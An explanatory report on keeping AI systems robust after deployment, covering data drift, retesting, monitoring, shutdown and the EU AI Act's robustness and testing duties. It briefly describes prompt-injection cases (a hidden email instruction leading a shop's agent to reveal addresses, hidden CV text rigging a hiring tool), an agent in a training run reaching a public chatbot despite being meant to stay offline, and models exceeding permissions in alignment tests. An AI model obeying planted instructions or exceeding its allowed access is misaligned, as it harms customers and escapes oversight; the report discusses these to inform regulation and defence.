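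These tests measured alignment, meaning how far a model acts as people intend, rather than resistance to attack. In an alignment test, a model may exceed its permissions even though nobody is trying to mislead it. A model could stay within its permissions for every honest user and still obey an instruction hidden in an email, so the decision is not evidence of how well GPT-6.1 Astra withstands prompt injection. It is relevant to Principle 1.4, which also requires a system to function appropriately in normal use.

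### Why a good result expires

A test result describes one version of a system under the conditions of the test. One practitioner surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues said robustness is valid only for a specific context and time.

*Data drift* is a change in the cases a system receives. If hospital A in the earlier example started using portable machines as often as hospital B, its miss rate would rise from 11.3% to 15.5%, even though the classifier had not changed.

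Models did much worse on the satellite images in WILDS that came from later years. Time may not explain the whole drop, because the score covers only the region where models did worst.

An update can make a system worse in one respect while improving it in another, as GPT-6.1 Astra's results show. An organisation that rents a language model from another company may not control these updates, so its records should list the outside models, data and software it relies on.

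New tools change the harm a failure can cause. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, an attack that previously produced a rude reply might redirect a parcel. New attacks can make a test result obsolete even when the system and its users stay the same, as happened with the results for most of the defences Nasr and colleagues retested.

### When to test again

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at planned intervals and after important changes. Each reassessment should identify which earlier conclusions the change affects, so a small change need not lead to a complete new test. Some practitioners warned against retesting after every minor change and against overburdening low-risk systems. For the classifier and the shop's agent, the triggers might be these:

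| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The hospital buys a new type of detector | Miss rate and false alarms on images from that detector |
| The supplier updates the language model | All the shop's claims, starting with the fixed set of tests |
| The agent gains a new tool | Attacks that try to misuse that tool |
| A researcher publishes a new attack | That attack, adapted to the agent |
| The shop changes the filter on outgoing email | Disclosures in English and Portuguese, and ordinary replies |

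Until the new test is complete, it is safest to restrict the system to the conditions already tested. The software can check which detector took an image and refuse images from unfamiliar detectors, and the shop can send all Portuguese emails to its staff. An instruction in the manual won't be enough if staff are busy. A hospital can also run an updated classifier in the background, as the health systems did with the old sepsis model, and compare its answers with the diagnoses before anyone acts on those answers.

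### What monitoring can detect

Some changes happen without notice, so the operator has to look for them. Monitoring inputs is quick because it doesn't require diagnoses. A program can detect, for example, that this month's X-rays are darker than last year's. But darker images may not affect the classifier, and the relation between images and diagnoses can change while the images look the same. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore say that people should check automated alerts before treating them as evidence that robustness has declined.

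Monitoring errors is more direct but slower. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital needs roughly this many confirmed pneumonia cases:

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

By the formula, detecting a rise from 8% to 12% would take about 320 cases, which a hospital with 25 confirmed cases a month would need 13 months to collect. Detecting a rise from 8% to 21% would take about 37 cases, or six weeks. Monitoring can catch a large decline in performance fairly quickly, but a smaller one could go undetected for a year. Hospitals that pool their results would detect the smaller decline sooner, provided it affects all of them.

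The calculation also assumes that the hospital learns which cases the classifier missed. If the classifier clears an X-ray and the patient goes home, the hospital may never get a correct diagnosis to compare with. Radiologists would find some of these errors by rereading a random sample of cleared X-rays. Successful attacks are harder to sample, since an attacker has a reason to make the result look ordinary.

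To find the cause of a problem, operators need records of the inputs, outputs, model version, settings and alerts. Owotogbe and colleagues want operators to keep these records for a defined period and protect them from alteration. Monitoring may be less common than the support for it suggests. In their survey, 81% of practitioners agreed that deployed systems need continuous monitoring, but only 23% had worked on monitoring robustness after deployment.

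### Stopping and retiring a system

Monitoring protects people only if somebody can act on an alert. The mechanisms for override, repair and decommissioning in Principle 1.4(b) make this possible. The OECD suggests preparing a response plan before deployment. The plan would specify which situations require correction, how to recognise them, who responds, what each person can decide, which steps are automatic, and whether the plan is binding.

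An incident at OpenAI shows why having the authority to stop a system matters as much as detecting a problem. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run (not GPT-6.1 Astra) reached a public chatbot although it was meant to work offline. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In those two and a half hours, an agent that answers ten customer emails a minute would answer another 1,500. The shop could set its software to suspend the agent's access to customer records as soon as an alert arrives, and have a person decide whether to restore it. False alarms would then interrupt the service, but waiting an hour for a reply harms customers less than having their address disclosed, which is hard to undo.

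Returning to an earlier version of the system is often the fastest repair, and it works if the update caused the problem. It doesn't help if the data have drifted or an attacker has a new method, and it may bring back a weakness the update had corrected. The earlier version therefore needs testing against current data and attacks before an emergency arises.

Decommissioning is appropriate when a system can no longer meet its limit and repair costs more than it is worth. Before decommissioning a classifier it depends on, a hospital needs enough radiologists to read the X-rays without it. An old model may also stay in use after a better one is released, as Epic's first sepsis model has.

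## Which laws and standards turn the principle into a duty?

The OECD can recommend that a hospital retire an outdated model, but it cannot compel it to. Among binding laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to Principle 1.4. The EU adopted it in 2024, and it applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most of its duties fall on *providers* of *high-risk* systems, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market.

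*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or its provider may intend it for one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as education. The X-ray classifier falls under Annex I as a medical device, and software that sorts job applications falls under Annex III. The online shop's email agent probably falls under neither.

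### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text of the main provision.

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but doesn't define "appropriate". The systems must also perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle, a requirement similar to the OECD principle.

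**Article 15(2)** requires the Commission to work with bodies that specialise in measurement to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no deadline and doesn't oblige providers to use the results.

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A hospital could therefore find out that the tests covered only one make of X-ray detector.

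**Article 15(4)** requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The text suggests technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A backup helps when a server crashes, but a second copy of the X-ray classifier would miss the same pneumonia cases as the first. A radiologist is a better fallback when the patients or machines are unfamiliar. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also prevent feedback loops as far as possible. For example, a classifier trained on its own unchecked diagnoses could learn to repeat its mistakes.

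**Article 15(5)** requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

The duty to test comes from Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 10 requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to work, as far as its purpose requires. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a cross-domain requirement. A provider could still meet it with data from the hospitals that helped develop the system, since neither article requires a test at an outside hospital.

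### What the wording leaves open

Principle 1.4 groups "robust, secure and safe" together, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness (paragraph 4) and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity (paragraph 5). Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, so a developer who reads only the Act's rules on robustness would overlook adversarial examples. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note that legal scholars had paid little attention to these provisions, and identify legal challenges and shortcomings in them.

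The Act requires both accuracy and resistance to attack but doesn't specify which should take priority when they conflict, as they often do in image classifiers, so a provider could favor either one and call the choice "appropriate".

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply, because the text does not settle whether it covers people who are allowed to use a system but manipulate it. A policyholder who uploads an altered X-ray to an insurer's website has permission to upload X-rays, and a chatbot user who types a jailbreak has permission to type. A court would probably hold that permission to use a system doesn't include permission to manipulate it, because the paragraph names adversarial examples, which attackers can often submit through the system's normal interface.

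The split between robustness and cybersecurity matters in practice because some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Systems that meet that law's conditions count as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that their declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, repeats the rule there to make it more visible. The rule does not cover robustness, so a company that sells recruitment software might meet the cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act and still have to show under the AI Act that its software can read foreign CVs.

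The Act is poorly suited to AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are unsuitable measures of how well an agent does its job, although robustness comes closest. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The agent faced a new setting and people who could easily manipulate it, the two problems that Principle 1.4 raises. But running a vending machine is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 15 would not have required testing for either problem.

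### Later dates and a long exemption

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the Omnibus to 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise compliance.

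Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling identical units without further certification. A classifier first sold in July 2028 could therefore enter new hospitals for years without having to meet Article 15. Moving it to another hospital doesn't change the design, even if the miss rate rises from 8% to 21%. Retraining it to correct the problem might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once, which gives the provider a reason not to retrain it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

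A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extends this to companies slightly above that size, so one with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million.

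One duty to withstand misuse starts much sooner and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. When authorities judge the safeguards, they must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is almost the OECD's own wording. The European Parliament and Council explain that this includes foreseeable ways of circumventing the safeguards, so systems must resist jailbreaks for this narrow category of content before providers can sell them.

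### Adversarial testing of the largest models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, whatever systems companies build on them. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

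The testing required by Article 55 has a narrower purpose than Article 15(5). A hidden instruction that makes a shop's agent reveal one customer's address is a successful attack, but hardly a systemic risk. Article 55 also sets no requirement for performance in new domains and no maximum success rate for attackers. However, the testing must reflect the "state of the art", and after Nasr and colleagues' results with adapted attacks, a developer who still runs only a fixed list of attacks would find it difficult to defend that as meeting the requirement.

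A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself gives relatively little attention. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but it has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard.

### How following a standard can prove compliance

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. A provider that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that those methods satisfy the law, which is harder when the law requires only what is "appropriate".

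Such standards matter more because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, can check its own product, declare that it complies and put it on the market. The standard would determine much of what the company has to check for.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for standards in May 2023 and were supposed to deliver them by the end of April 2025. To save time after missing that date, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the final vote if it passed the *enquiry*, the stage at which national members comment and vote on it. They would deal with the comments in the next version. If a reviewer says that a robustness test is too weak, the published standard could therefore still contain that test until it is revised.

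The table shows the latest known stage of the most relevant documents.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Originally accuracy and robustness, now transparency | Draft |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project started in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment for neural networks | Technical report, adopted in Europe |
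| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published in 2023, not adopted in Europe by late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft of December 2025 |

The cybersecurity draft is the more advanced of the two draft standards that providers need for Article 15. Its scope repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The public comment period in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Until the EU lists a final version, following the draft gives no presumption of conformity.

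The standard for robustness is less settled. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* describes a planned "trustworthiness framework" that would answer the Commission's requests on robustness and accuracy. Its second part was to cover both, and ISS, Serbia's standards institute, closed comments on that draft in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg, listed the second part under transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records that a separate part on accuracy started in August, but that part's title doesn't mention robustness. The Luxembourg list covers only major projects, so work on robustness may be under way elsewhere, but these entries don't show which European standard will define robustness for Article 15.

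The ISO/IEC series doesn't fill this gap. Its first part is a technical report that describes methods and gives no presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. The third part, whose test methods are mainly statistical, contains firmer obligations. Under this draft, an organisation must regularly collect data that represent how the system is being used and test them against the original thresholds. It must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as poor light with a noisy sensor. These obligations would support Article 15's requirement for consistent performance over the lifecycle, but the document applies only to neural networks and is still an international draft.

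### General standards or one for each sector?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that standards for all kinds of AI leave providers too much choice. In its request, the Commission asks for a range of technical options, guidance on choosing between them and, where relevant, specifications for particular uses. Its research centre instead wants a few general requirements that are clear enough to apply directly, with rules for individual sectors only when strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to make requirements both general and directly applicable.

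The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes robustness inside a system's intended domain from robustness outside it, so much can depend on how the provider defines that domain. One company could define the domain of its X-ray classifier as adult patients in any European hospital, and another as adult patients X-rayed on one type of machine. A European hospital with different machines would be inside the first domain but outside the second. Both companies could follow the draft and produce evidence that a buyer can't compare. Even a change in the mix of cases can count as a robustness problem under the draft, as when a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women has mostly male users.

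Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system. General standards would define terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant disturbances and where in the lifecycle they arise. A shared repository would collect recommended tests, benchmarks and experience from *regulatory sandboxes*, supervised schemes in which companies can test systems before sale. Providers could propose new methods without waiting for the next edition of a standard.

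There is a good case for general rules too. One company may sell the same document-reading software to hospitals, banks and employers, and three sector standards could require it to run three versions of the same test. General standards are also easier to maintain, and they cover uses that have no separate standard yet. Since the standards bodies could not finish the general standards on time, asking them for a dozen sector standards as well might cause further delays. An open repository can become outdated. The OECD's catalogue also accepts entries from outsiders, and Tamponi and colleagues themselves describe it as out of date.

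A compromise would be to set general rules for the form of the evidence and let each sector decide its content. Every provider would have to state the permitted changes, set thresholds before testing and report the worst result as well as the average. For an X-ray classifier, for example, doctors and device specialists would decide which machines and patient groups it must cover. This would give providers less room to choose an easy claim, without requiring a complete new standard for every field.

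### Three other countries that have adopted the principles

The United States, South Korea and Canada have all adopted the OECD Recommendation but turn much less of Principle 1.4 into law.

| Place | Who must comply | What they must assess | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Differences in selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor and the city's consumer agency |
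| California | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses and publishes | The state's attorney general |
| South Korea | Developers of very large models and operators of "high-impact" AI | Risks throughout the lifecycle, with a risk management plan for high-impact uses | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Canada | Federal departments that automate decisions | Impact on the public, biases in the data and later outcomes | Expert reviewers for decisions with greater impact |

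The United States has no general federal law on AI robustness. NIST's risk management framework covers robustness in detail, but it is voluntary. State and city laws cover particular problems. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires a yearly independent audit, which is stricter than the self-assessment that the EU allows for recruitment software. But the audit tests only for discrimination, so a tool could pass it and still rank a candidate first because the CV contains hidden text telling the model to do so.

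South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers several sectors, as the EU's AI Act does. It requires risk management but doesn't itself prescribe tests against attackers or on data from a new setting. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A large developer would spend more than the maximum fine on a week of red teaming, so the fine alone gives it little reason to test.

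Canada's government proposed a general AI law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. The remaining binding rules apply to the government's own systems. The most relevant Canadian text is a voluntary 2023 code for developers of generative AI, which asks signatories to conduct adversarial testing, protect against data poisoning and test their systems across a variety of tasks and contexts.

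### Medical devices have older rules

Medical regulators required evidence of safety and performance long before AI laws existed. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs a diagnosis normally needs approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products. The manufacturer must present a clinical evaluation, show that the software performs reliably in its intended use, protect it against unauthorised access and keep collecting data after sale. An X-ray classifier therefore already needs outside assessment, although Article 15 of the EU AI Act will not apply to it before August 2028.

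The clinical evaluation covers performance at new hospitals more directly than resistance to adversarial examples. A notified body can ask whether the patients in a study resemble those who will use the device. Protection against unauthorised access does not stop an altered image submitted through the normal upload page. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British device regulators published joint, non-binding principles for machine learning that come close to a cross-domain test. They advise manufacturers to keep training and test data independent and to consider whether both come from the same patients, equipment or sites.

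In the United States, manufacturers must also give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses before it approves a device that can connect to the internet. They can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, along with the tests they will run on each updated version. A manufacturer could then retrain a classifier for a new detector without applying again, if the update passes the agreed tests. The EU's exemption for old systems, by contrast, may discourage such updates.

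The Omnibus could narrow Article 15 for medical devices. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law offers equivalent protection, so that this law can apply instead of the Act's requirements. Manufacturers would then not have to prove the same thing twice. Whether this weakens protection against attacks depends on what the Commission accepts as equivalent.

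### Who enforces the duties?

Authorities can't yet fine providers for breaching Article 15, because the article doesn't apply to any system before December 2027. The Commission gained the power to fine developers under Article 55 only about two months ago. An absence of fines so far would therefore be weak evidence of whether developers comply.

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Omnibus also makes it responsible for supervising most systems that a company or corporate group builds on its own model. The Office can order access to a system, inspect business premises and appoint outside experts. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that keep refusing to cooperate. It must publish its decisions on breaches, including any penalties, so outsiders will eventually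 be able to see what it regards as inadequate testing.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing the work between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action on agents. Suppose the online shop's agent runs on another company's model and a hidden instruction makes it reveal customers' addresses. The AI Office is responsible for the model and a national authority for the shop's system, and each might place the fault in the part the other oversees. The agent is probably not high-risk, so neither could rely on Article 15. A data protection authority might act first, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to secure personal data and test their security measures regularly.
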